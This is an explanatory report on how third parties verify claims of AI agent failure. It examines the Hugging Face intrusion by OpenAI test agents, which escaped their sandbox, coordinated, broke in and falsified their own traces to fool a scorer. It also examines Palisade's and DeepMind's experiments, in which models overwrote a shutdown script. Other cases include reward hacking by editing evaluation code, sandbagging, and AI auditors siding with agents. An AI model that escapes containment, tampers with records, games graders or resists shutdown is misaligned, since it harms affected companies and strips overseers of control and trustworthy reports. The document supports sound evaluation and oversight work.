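# How a third party can verify a claim that an AI agent failed when runs do not repeat

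## What has to be checked when an agent is said to have failed

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. It calls a tool, such as a database query or a web browser, reads the result, and then continues. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and manage files. Developers and outside evaluators test agents, and sometimes report that one cheated on its task, deleted data or resisted shutdown. Such a report can delay a product or prompt a regulator to act, so people who had no part in the test have reason to check it.

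Repeating an experiment is the usual way to check it, but this works less well with agents. The same agent may take a different path each time it attempts the same task, and the model and its tools may have changed before a second team tests them. If the second team sees no failure, the original report may be wrong, the failure may be rare, or the second team may have unknowingly tested something else.

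### How a run works

A run begins when the harness, the program around the model, assembles a prompt from the task, any standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with text, often some written reasoning followed by a tool call. The harness carries out the call in the environment (the files, software, databases and accounts the agent works on) and adds the result to the next prompt. This repeats until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. A grader, which may be code, a person or a second language model, then scores the run. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that the instructions come partly from the test's designers, partly from the harness and partly from the model's provider, so it can take effort to work out what the agent saw.

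The full record of a run, called its trace, contains the prompts, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final output. Even a full trace may not show what happened in the environment. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent says it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, therefore want developers to record each tool's state before, during and after use, along with the exact model version and its settings. Kirgis and colleagues would add the grader's input, scoring rules and decision. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, propose publishing such a record for every reported score, with crashes logged as events and a list of whatever the score left out.

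### Three claims in one report

Suppose an evaluator gives a test agent a copy of a company's customer database and tells it to tidy up by merging duplicates and removing dead entries. The evaluator runs this test 40 times from the same starting copy. In three runs, the agent deletes live records belonging to customers with open orders. The evaluator reports that the agent deleted live data in run 17, that it does so in 7.5% of runs, and that it does so because it puts a clean-looking result ahead of its instructions. The agent's developer repeats the test ten times, sees no live records deleted, and calls the report false.

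A claim that an agent did a particular thing in run 17 is an occurrence claim, and the evidence for it has to come from that run. Bousetouane (2026), in *EIO-Agents*, a proposed specification for evaluation records, separates whether a behaviour happened from whether it recurred, so a later clean run does not disprove an occurrence that the evidence supports. Bousetouane also sorts evidence by whether it can show what the agent did. A tool result can, if the record cites the call that produced it, but a user's message, a retrieved document or a judge model's opinion cannot. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applies a similar rule, counting an event as executed only if it points to a session, a tool call, an artifact or a checkpoint. For run 17, the delete command, the database's reply and a comparison of the database before and after would therefore be much stronger evidence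 than the agent's closing remark that it removed some stale entries.

Bousetouane's scheme can treat a behaviour as proven when a check observes only something narrower, as long as that observation recurs in every retest. This part of the scheme is harder to accept. A check for delete commands could detect one in every retest without showing whether the deleted rows were live, so somebody has to look at the rows.

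The 7.5% figure is a rate claim, meaning a claim about how often an agent does something under stated conditions. Checking it requires all the runs, the conditions, and the rule for counting a deletion. If six of the 40 runs crashed before the agent reached the database, the rate among working runs is 3 in 34, or 8.8%. If the evaluator ran the test 400 times and published only the 40 runs that contained all the deletions, the rate is below 1%. Evaluators often don't report crashed runs. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models and found none that reported failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. Even if every run is reported and counted correctly, 3 in 40 is only an estimate, and a confidence interval can express its uncertainty.

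An explanation claim is about why the agent deleted the records, and the three deletions support this kind of claim least. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that claims about behaviour, its effects and its causes each need their own experimental support, because different processes can produce the same surface behaviour. They list ambiguous instructions, role-play, training that rewards finishing the task, and a real internal goal as possible causes. In the database case, the agent may have assumed that an empty "last login" field meant the account was dead. The evaluator could test this by explaining the field in the prompt, rerunning the test many times, and checking whether the deletions stop.

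*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) shows what happens when researchers skip such comparisons. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams credited apes with language based on striking anecdotes. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every interaction between the chimpanzee Nim and his trainers. Nim did make the signs, but Terrace found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting them. An agent's written reasoning often states a motive, but Ezell and colleagues caution that this text does not always match the process behind the action, so reading it does not remove the need for such comparisons.

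### Where runs diverge

Suppose the developer ran its ten tests in good faith. Any of the following could still have made them differ from the evaluator's.

- Sampling: the model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from weighted candidates, and one early draw can send the whole run down another path.
- Numerical noise on the server: the same prompt can yield slightly different weights depending on the hardware and on the other requests in progress.
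- Silent model updates: a provider can change the model behind a name without announcing it.
- Changed websites and tools: the pages, software packages and online services that the agent uses may have moved on since the original test.
- Timing: a slow server or a tight time limit can end a run before the agent reaches the harmful step.
- The grader: two graders may apply different rules, and a judge model may score the same trace differently on two occasions.

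Testers can use two settings to reduce some of the variation that sampling causes between runs. Temperature controls how random the draw is, and at 0 the model always takes its top-scoring token. A seed is a number that fixes a program's pseudorandom choices. Neither setting keeps the model itself from changing, as Abraham and Bucknall (2026) stress in *Silent Updates*. They found that the single model name deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent tiny prompts every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, and detected 37 likely changes in a little over four months.

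The effects of tools and timing can be just as large. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, and found that 28 needed repair. In 43% of those, something outside the task had changed after release. They also found that a longer time limit closed a gap of 20 percentage points between harnesses running the same model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point difference on the same benchmark between the tightest and loosest limits on machine resources, with the same model, harness and tasks. Anthropic's engineers also had the impression that pass rates varied with the time of day, but they did not measure this formally.

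### Four ways to check

An outsider has four checks available, which differ in how much of the original run they keep.

| Check | Model outputs | Tool results | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the trace | recorded | recorded | the reader's judgement |
| Rescoring | recorded | recorded | the grader or its rule |
| Replay | recorded | recorded | the harness's execution |
| Rerun | fresh | fresh | the whole run |

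If the record is sound, reading the trace of run 17 can establish that the deletion happened. The trace also shows what instructions the agent had received, which bears on whether the deletion counts as disobedience. Kirgis and colleagues use database deletion as their example of a rare event that a person can easily confirm by hand. Missing a case is the greater danger, so somebody should also read the 37 traces that the evaluator marked as clean. Reading the traces cannot establish what the agent would do in a forty-first run.

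Rescoring applies a different grader or rule to the same records of a run. If the evaluator counted any customer with an order in the past two years as live, a one-year rule might reduce the number of live customers deleted from 3 to 1. Gupta and colleagues rescored identical model outputs under different judge settings and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. Masters and colleagues changed benchmark scores by as much as 20.9 percentage points by changing only the reporting rule. Checking the rule may also reveal a requirement that the agent was never given. Buchanan and colleagues found a Terminal-Bench grader that required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the task's instructions had not mentioned. Similarly, if the evaluator never told the agent which customers were live, the agent still deleted the customer records, but the claim that it ignored instructions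 looks weak. Rescoring cannot recover information that the original record of the run left out.

In a replay, the investigator runs the harness again and feeds it the recorded model outputs and tool results, so the model generates nothing. For run 17, this tests whether the harness issues that delete command when it receives that model output. It could reveal that the harness cut off the end of a long command and so lost the condition that limited the deletion to duplicates. If there is an environment snapshot, a saved copy of the database and software as they were before the run, the investigator can also execute the command on the copy to see which rows it deletes. A replay does not show how often the model would write such a command. It also won't detect a careful forgery, because an invented trace whose parts are consistent can replay as smoothly as a real one.

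Only a rerun, which starts the agent afresh, yields new data about the deletion rate, but its results are easy to misread. If the true rate is exactly 7.5% and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no deletion in ten reruns is 0.925¹⁰, or about 46%, so the developer's ten clean runs would be unsurprising. Over 40 reruns the chance falls to about 4%. Forty clean reruns would therefore make a real difference between the two tests a serious possibility, though the difference could lie in the model, the tools or the servers rather than in the evaluator's honesty. Clean reruns do not change what happened in run 17. Reruns that change one condition at a time, such as the wording of the instruction, can also test the explanation for the failure.

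A rerun without the failure counts against the claim only if the agent had the chance to fail. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) describes resetting the state between questions and checking for login errors and missing data before scoring. Without those checks, a run in which the agent never got into the database would count as one in which it left the records alone. Published accounts also often lack the detail needed for a faithful rerun. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, found that none of eight papers on agent benchmarks identified the exact software image of the test environment. Legal terms can also restrict reruns. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the terms of service of six of nine model providers either forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses in words that could cover it.

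### Whether to trust the record

Reading, rescoring and replay all rely on the record, so they are safe only if it has three properties. Integrity means that nobody has changed the record since it was created. Completeness means that nothing relevant is missing, including unreported runs. Authenticity means that the record came from the model and system it is said to have come from. A record can have one of these properties and lack the others. The evaluator could seal the trace of run 17 as soon as it ended but fail to report 360 uneventful runs, or could publish all 40 traces unaltered when they came from a cheaper model than the one in the report. With commercial models, outsiders mostly have to take authenticity on trust. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers let an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the published safety evaluation.

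An evaluator has a reason to report runs selectively, because alarming results bring attention. Summerfield and colleagues describe the ape-language researchers as strongly motivated to prove their hypothesis, and recount that collaborators accused one researcher of picking out anecdotes for the media. An evaluator can mislead without forging anything, by leaving out runs where nothing alarming happened. The developer usually has the opposite incentive and better access, since it often holds the only full copy of the logs and the version history. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find. Logs can also expire before anyone asks for them. They report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default.

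The agent can also corrupt the record, whether or not it has anything like a motive. Kirgis and colleagues list cases, documented by the evaluation group METR, in which agents modified the evaluation code so that it reported success regardless of the actual result. An agent with permission to tidy a whole machine might delete the log of its own deletions along with other unneeded files. Sealing the log afterwards would not recover the missing entries. They could be recovered only if a separate process that the agent could not alter had been copying the log during the run.

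## The Hugging Face intrusion: outside investigators work from the agents' traces

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, the agent is given a software flaw and must use it to capture a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, cut off from the internet. Many agents had tasks that nobody could solve with the flaw provided. Some of the agents looked for ways to cheat, reached the internet, and found one another on an improvised message board. Between July 11 and July 13, hundreds of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

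Nobody can rerun the intrusion, so anyone who wants to know what the agents did has to work from records. OpenAI stopped all use of the main model on July 25 and removed the message board's server from its test environment. Hugging Face has closed the security holes that let the agents in.

### How two companies found they had the same case

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, describes an intrusion by an autonomous agent system and a log of more than 17,000 events. The company could not yet say which model had driven the agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

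On July 19 an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in its systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside storage account that the agents had been using. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

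These matches are strong evidence because each company had found the three details in its own records, and Hugging Face's public notice had mentioned none of them. The matches support an occurrence claim, that agents running at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. They do not show how many agents took part, what instructions the agents had, or why they broke in. Most of the evidence on those points was in the agents' traces, which OpenAI held.

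### Six days on site

OpenAI let three outside investigators read the agents' traces. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between the end of July and August 16. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety research group Redwood Research, took part as a METR contractor.

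The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed to the incident. OpenAI asked for the last question. The questions cover occurrence claims and explanation claims, but no rate claim about the models in general, because the agreement left out whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern.

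The investigators had two main sources of evidence. The first was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files that the agents had split up to send, and together the entries made up over 70,000 messages and files. The second was about 1,300 traces, many of them millions of tokens long, which included the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no fee but accepted free credits to run OpenAI's models as analysts, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

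The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. They also could not query the main model, an internal research model trained for persistence, which OpenAI said was closed to its own researchers too. This limited what the investigators could establish about causes. For example, they could not give the same model only solvable tasks and see whether it still looked for ways to cheat.

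Even so, the traces showed Wijk and colleagues a good deal that Hugging Face could not have known. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and roughly 700 of those had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model. The rest ran on OpenAI's publicly sold model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards reduced.

The traces also changed the account of the motive. In the summary of its later technical timeline, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face inferred that the agent had wanted to steal the test's solutions. The agents' reasoning and messages indicated instead that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed that the scorer would read their traces and reject any flag obtained in the wrong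 way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

The agents' written reasoning cannot establish their motive by itself, but they also gave each other assignments on the board that fit the same motive. Without reruns, the explanation still depends on how well the reasoning and the assignments agree.

### Were the traces complete?

On their first visit, the investigators had far fewer than 1,300 traces. OpenAI gave them about 80, then about 200 more, and they received the full copy of the board late on the last day. OpenAI had picked these traces by searching for keywords tied to the break-in, such as Hugging Face's web domain. Such a search finds agents that did what the searcher already knew about. After this visit, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know what was missing.

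The investigators could use the message board to check whether the traces were complete. Each message must have come from an agent or from a script that an agent had left running, so a complete set of traces would show every message being written.

1. Draw 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out file fragments.
2. For each message, have an AI analyst search all the traces for the tool call that wrote it.
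3. Where the search fails, look for the likely author by name and context, and try to find out why the call is missing.
4. Use the share of messages found as an estimate of how much of the board's activity the traces cover.

Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of them to their authors in the early set of about 285 traces. OpenAI traced six with a more thorough search. It then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, of which around 300 were clearly about the attack. It could trace 25% of those, and estimated that the early set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

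They had asked for broader data after the first visit, and OpenAI had replied that assembling it would take substantial extra time. After the check exposed the gap, OpenAI supplied 1,196 traces chosen by a much simpler rule. The rule selected every ExploitGym trace from July 7 to July 13, for either of the two models, that contained the board's address followed by the two letters that agents put at the start of their messages. An outsider can work out what such a simple rule would miss.

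The investigators drew a fresh sample of 100 messages and searched the enlarged set. This time the analyst found the exact tool call for 93 of them. For six more it found the probable author but not the action, usually because the trace broke off too early or because a reset of the agent's machine had wiped the relevant stretch. It found no author for one. (The detailed breakdown in the published report adds up to 101, so the investigators seem to have counted one message twice.)

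Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the traces capture a bit over 90% of it. Finding 99 authors in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share as low as about 94.6%, and finding 93 tool calls is compatible with a share between about 86% and 97%. The sample alone therefore doesn't quite support "well over 95%". An AI analyst did the searching, and any false matches would have inflated the result. Neither point puts the main findings in doubt, since even 86% is a large improvement on 30%.

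A more serious weakness is that the investigators used the board both to choose the traces and to test them. If an agent attacked Hugging Face without using the board, its trace would be missing and the check would not reveal the gap. Agents did communicate by other routes. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the server, but the investigators say they did not examine that estimate carefully. A sample drawn from Hugging Face's logs would better test for missing attackers, because those logs could contain an agent's actions even if it had posted nothing.

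The check would also miss deleted messages. The investigators searched the traces for deletions and found that agents had tried to delete messages but never succeeded. However, OpenAI copied the board on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the system that ran it, and the investigators had no traces from that later episode. They consider significant tampering with the board unlikely but cannot rule it out.

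The larger set of traces changed the investigators' understanding as well as their confidence. On earlier visits they had thought "PHASEONE", a word that recurred on the board, was a stage in some joint project. Once they had nearly all the traces, they learned that it was usually the name of a single agent, which had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. They did not discover until the third visit that some of the traces contained false entries.

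### Putting times on the actions

The investigators needed times to establish who did what first, but the traces gave only approximate times for the start and end of each run. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the time of every action with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the real time, for example by asking its machine for the date. They estimated the times in between from the number of steps. If an agent saw 10:00 at one step and 10:20 forty steps later, they would estimate 10:05 for the tenth step after the first reading.

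They tested this by hiding a known time, estimating it from its neighbours, and measuring the error. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates fell within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. The investigators point out that these results make the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster. A hidden time therefore usually had a close neighbour, whereas many real actions did not.

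They also chose 20 actions and asked OpenAI for the correct times. For the ten actions where the agent had seen a clock, the times in the traces matched OpenAI's to within seconds. For the other ten, which fell between such moments, the estimates were within a few minutes. Twenty is a small sample, but this test compares the times with a source outside the traces. The other test, which hid a time and recovered it from its neighbours, shows only that the times within a trace agree with each other, so a trace could pass it even if all its times were wrong.

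The resulting timeline is accurate enough to show that hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face within hours of a breakthrough on July 11. It cannot reliably show which of two agents acted first if they acted a minute apart. Even the hour can be wrong near the start or end of a trace, where there may be no known time close by.

### False entries in the traces

The agents had falsified parts of more than 7% of the traces, all on a small scale as far as the investigators could see. This undermines most ways of reading a trace, which assume that the agent cannot alter it. Bousetouane's rule for tool results, for example, works only if the agent cannot change the recorded results. Sealing the traces after each run would only have preserved the false entries.

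A few false entries in some of the agents' traces would hardly change the finding that about 700 agents joined the attack. A claim that one named agent ran a particular command is more vulnerable to false entries, so it needs support from evidence that agent could not alter, such as another agent's trace or Hugging Face's own logs.

In every case the investigators saw, agents that reasoned about altering their traces wanted to convince the scorer that they had captured the flag properly. They had no reason to invent an attack on Hugging Face, so an entry that shows an agent misbehaving is more believable than one that shows it behaving well. The investigators also searched for agents that planned to disguise their written reasoning to fool the scorer, and found no evidence of this. The reasoning often openly discussed what the agent was about to falsify.

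Wijk and colleagues give several reasons for still relying on the traces. The false entries they found were obvious tests, and they found no subtler or more extensive cases when they looked. They also argue that if agents had progressed from crude tests to tampering that leaves no sign, some traces should contain attempts of middling quality, because the difference in skill between the two is large.

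That last argument is reasonable, but agents on the board shared finished tools with each other, so an agent could have adopted a good method without leaving any clumsy attempts of its own. The agent that developed the method should still have left some, unless they fell in a missing stretch. The investigators also know that their count is too low, because the AI search that produced it missed several cases they found by other means, including one by the agent that had started the board.

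The investigators had little choice but to rely on the agents' traces, because no other record contained the agents' reasoning and a rerun was impossible. But they could link messages on the board to the agents that wrote and read them, so much of the account rests on two records instead of one.

Future investigators may find it harder to work from agents' traces. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, by the economists Gans and Holden (2026), applies a model of audits to this incident. In the model, the violations that stronger auditing fails to deter are better hidden. The ExploitGym agents worked on their traces because they expected a scorer to read them. If later models expect human investigators to read their reasoning, that reasoning may become less frank.

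### AI analysts reading AI agents

The three investigators could not read 1,300 traces of this length in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed subordinate agents. These AI analysts ran twelve searches across all the traces, each for one kind of behaviour, and wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could, but say they had to defer to the AI analysts to a substantial extent.

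The analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early figure. Another reported differences between two sets of traces, but it had made the differences up. An early search for deception missed the false entries.

Some of the errors favored the agents. The investigators found that Sol often took on the point of view of the agent whose trace it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. Another analyst, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have *overstated* how worrying it was.

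Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents, so an analyst might share those agents' blind spots or cover for them. The investigators saw no analyst lie, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. Using a model from another developer would have reduced this risk. Hugging Face used one in its own investigation, running GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack logs. For the same reason, OpenAI had to give the METR and Redwood investigators a version of Sol without its cybersecurity filters.

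*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested how well several models do this kind of reading, using agent logs in which human reviewers had already labelled the misbehaviour. With the threshold set so that an auditor wrongly flagged 5% of clean logs, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) and around 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately doing badly to hide an ability). Most of the sandbagging was artificial, since researchers had told the models to do it. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused the auditing task.

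The effect of a 5% false-alarm rate depends on how common the behaviour is. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news item on the study, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. In the Hugging Face case, about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack. An auditor with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 25 of the other 500, which barely affects the total. The investigators also searched for agents that had thought of warning a human, and found between three and six. For something that rare, the same rate across 1,300 traces would produce about 65 false alarms, and a person would have to read every one.

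Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. The totals in the METR and Redwood investigation are therefore more reliable than its statements that something never happened. Even the totals may be less reliable than Hall and Thompson's conclusion suggests, because the investigators' analysts had to follow hundreds of agents writing to each other in abbreviations, which is harder than reading an ordinary benchmark run.

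### Comparing the records

Hugging Face built its account without OpenAI's traces. While stopping the intrusion, it recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had taken over and matched them with logs from its own platform. The timeline summary that Schneier on Security reprints covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, sorted into about 6,280 clusters. Fortune (2026) reported that most of these actions failed, and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that every destructive cloud command the agent issued had been set only to simulate the action. This suggests that the agents were not trying to cause damage, and the evidence does not depend on their written reasoning.

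The security company HiddenLayer collected another, smaller record from two public repositories where the agents had stored files. Its *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes 510 files retrieved out of 544 listed. HiddenLayer received no private data, so this record does not depend on either company's cooperation. HiddenLayer acknowledges that examining the files cannot independently prove where they came from.

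| Record | Who supplied it | What it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action timeline | Hugging Face | about 17,600 actions, July 9–13 | the agents' reasoning |
| Traces | OpenAI | about 1,300 runs, mainly July 7–13 | lost stretches and some false entries |
| Message board | OpenAI | over 70,000 messages and files | other channels and possible deletions |
| Stored files | HiddenLayer | under nine hours, July 11–12 | proof of where the files came from |

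The records match closely on timing. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives Hugging Face's daily action counts, which peak at 7,677 on July 11. Message board traffic peaks on the same day. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13, and the traces from that day show agents discovering that their credentials no longer worked.

The agents uploaded HiddenLayer's files between 17:01 on July 11 and 01:38 on July 12, Greenwich time. According to the times that Wijk and colleagues reconstructed from the traces, an agent first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's machines at around 16:00 on July 11, about an hour before the first upload. A large share of the agents on the board stopped together at around 01:30 on July 12, within minutes of the last upload. HiddenLayer published on July 31, before anyone had reconstructed the times in the traces, so it could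 not have fitted its dates to them.

HiddenLayer was less accurate about who was behind the files. It found several versions of the same tools and pictured a single capable actor with a poor memory and no coherent strategy, though it listed parallel copies of a model as one possible explanation. The traces support that explanation, since hundreds of agents were at work, often repeating each other's efforts. The files were good evidence of what the agents had built but much weaker evidence of how many there were.

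Agreement between OpenAI's technical report and the METR and Redwood report deserves less weight because both rest largely on OpenAI's traces. OpenAI also drew on the investigators' findings for its own account, and the investigators took some technical details from the two companies' timelines. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the two reports differ in small ways. For example, OpenAI writes that an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on July 10, while the investigators mention two working ones. Both could be true if only two of the 14 worked, but neither report explains the difference.

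On some points there is only one party's word:

- OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the traces. The investigators noticed no sign of redaction but had no separate copy to compare.
- OpenAI described the main model as a research prototype that it never meant to release.
- OpenAI said that it had wiped an earlier message board on July 6, and that nothing critical to the incident happened between June 26 and that date. The investigators saw a single trace from before the wipe.
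- Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to the tests. The extent of the damage lay outside the investigators' questions.

### Scope and redaction

The terms of the investigation are open to criticism. OpenAI chose the period, June 26 to July 13, which left out the message boards its agents had used in training since May and their later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes. Some of the most damaging facts fall in those excluded areas. OpenAI's own report states that on June 27 its staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, and that the on-call responders advised there was no need to stop it. The investigators had no mandate to examine that decision.

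OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The private version contained over 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 into the public version, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. OpenAI removed part of the method for reconstructing times too, so readers cannot check how the investigators adjusted for resets. The investigators also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on drafts.

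METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues write that they knew they risked discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this concern affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims. They also credit OpenAI with answering questions freely and with twice inviting them back to work on gaps they had reported.

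The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is useful because they could have withheld or changed the statement if OpenAI had suppressed something that mattered. Readers must still accept the investigators' view of what was important. Someone who doubts the count of 700 attackers, or the account of the attackers' motive, cannot check the 1,300 traces unless OpenAI gives another team access.

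## The shutdown tests: a second team reruns a published experiment and reads it differently

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, published an experiment in 2025 that, unlike the Hugging Face intrusion, anyone with access to the right models could rerun. Palisade reported that some of OpenAI's models disabled a script that was about to shut down the computer they were working on. A team at Google DeepMind rebuilt the experiment and also saw agents resist shutdown. The DeepMind team blamed unclear instructions, but Palisade thinks those can't be the whole explanation.

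### Maths problems and a shutdown script

In each run, the agent works at the command line of an isolated computer. It is asked to solve a short series of simple maths problems, requesting each one with a command. After the third problem, a warning appears that the next request will shut down the machine. The agent can read and change the script that carries out the shutdown. If it requests the next problem, the machine shuts down before the task is finished. If it first overwrites the script with one that does nothing, it can request the remaining problems and submit its answers.

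Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance*, a post from July 2025, reports that o3, then OpenAI's most capable model, sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Those runs included no instruction to allow the shutdown. Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reports that, with this instruction, o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, codex-mini (a small coding model) in 12 and o4-mini in 1. The Claude, Gemini and Grok models allowed the shutdown every time when given the instruction.

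Some readers objected that the agents still had two conflicting instructions, since an agent that accepts the shutdown cannot finish the problems. Palisade therefore wrote four clearer prompts and ran each experiment 200 times. The strictest prompt included an instruction in capitals to allow the shutdown even with the task unfinished, and added "This should take priority over literally any other instruction." Clearer wording reduced sabotage, but OpenAI's models still often disabled the script. Codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs where it was told to allow one even with the task unfinished.

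Palisade changed other parts of the setup as well as the wording between the earlier result of 12 in 100 and that 47%, so the increase doesn't show that clearer wording made codex-mini worse. The change with the largest effect moved the shutdown instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. OpenAI trains its models to put developers' instructions above users', so the move should have reduced sabotage, but sabotage increased and Palisade could not say why.

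### What Palisade published

Palisade released its prompts, its code and its unfiltered traces, and outsiders used each of them.

- Traces: DeepMind's team began before the code was out, so it reconstructed the environment from the traces and checked that its agents behaved consistently with many of them.
- Prompts: the team ran Palisade's original instructions in its own version of the environment and got strong resistance to shutdown. It later tried Palisade's stricter prompts as well.
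- Code: other people could rerun Palisade's own test, or change only the wording.

BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes one such rerun, which a participant in an AI safety project sprint completed in a week. With Palisade's code and a system prompt that told the agent to allow shutdown, o4-mini sabotaged the shutdown script in about 15 of 100 runs. Palisade had reported sabotage in 23.4% of 1,000 runs with the same model and condition. If the true rate were still 23.4%, a sample of 100 would contain 15 or fewer cases only about 3% of the time, though the participant considers the difference unsurprising for a small sample. The model offered under that name may have changed between the two tests, or the low count may be due to chance. Either way, someone outside Palisade observed the same behaviour with the same code.

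### DeepMind changes the conditions

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports tests by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally. The team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions.

| Condition | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
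| Instruction that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the agent submits its answers | 100% |

The team then tried the last three conditions on o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs each, and both models complied every time. Because the team had written the clarified instructions while working with Gemini, these runs also tested whether the instructions worked on other models.

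DeepMind counted a run as compliant only if Gemini immediately asked for the next problem. Reading the script or trying to submit answers early counted as non-compliance, so the 7% compliance rate does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the script in the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage as non-compliance. This difference may be why Palisade saw Gemini comply in all 100 of its runs with the shutdown instruction, while DeepMind reported 84% compliance. In the other 16%, Gemini sometimes just listed the files, and sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or stop it from running. Applying one rule to both sets of traces would show whether the behaviour differed.

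The final condition, in which the shutdown comes after the task, is the most informative about motive. If Gemini resisted because of a drive to survive, it should resist this shutdown too, since it also ends the run, but if it resisted in order to finish the problems, it would no longer have a reason to. It complied in all 1,000 runs, which favours the explanation that it resisted to finish the problems.

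DeepMind's test of the replacement warning could not have detected a modest effect, because compliance had already reached 100% before DeepMind added the warning. Palisade had added a similar warning to prompts under which some agents were already resisting. Its warning said that the machine held the agent's only copy and that the agent would "never run again" if shut down. Sabotage rose substantially in every model tested, in about 1,000 runs per experiment, though Palisade thinks the models probably recognised the situation as fictional. The two results are compatible if a threat matters only when the instructions leave the agent some room to resist.

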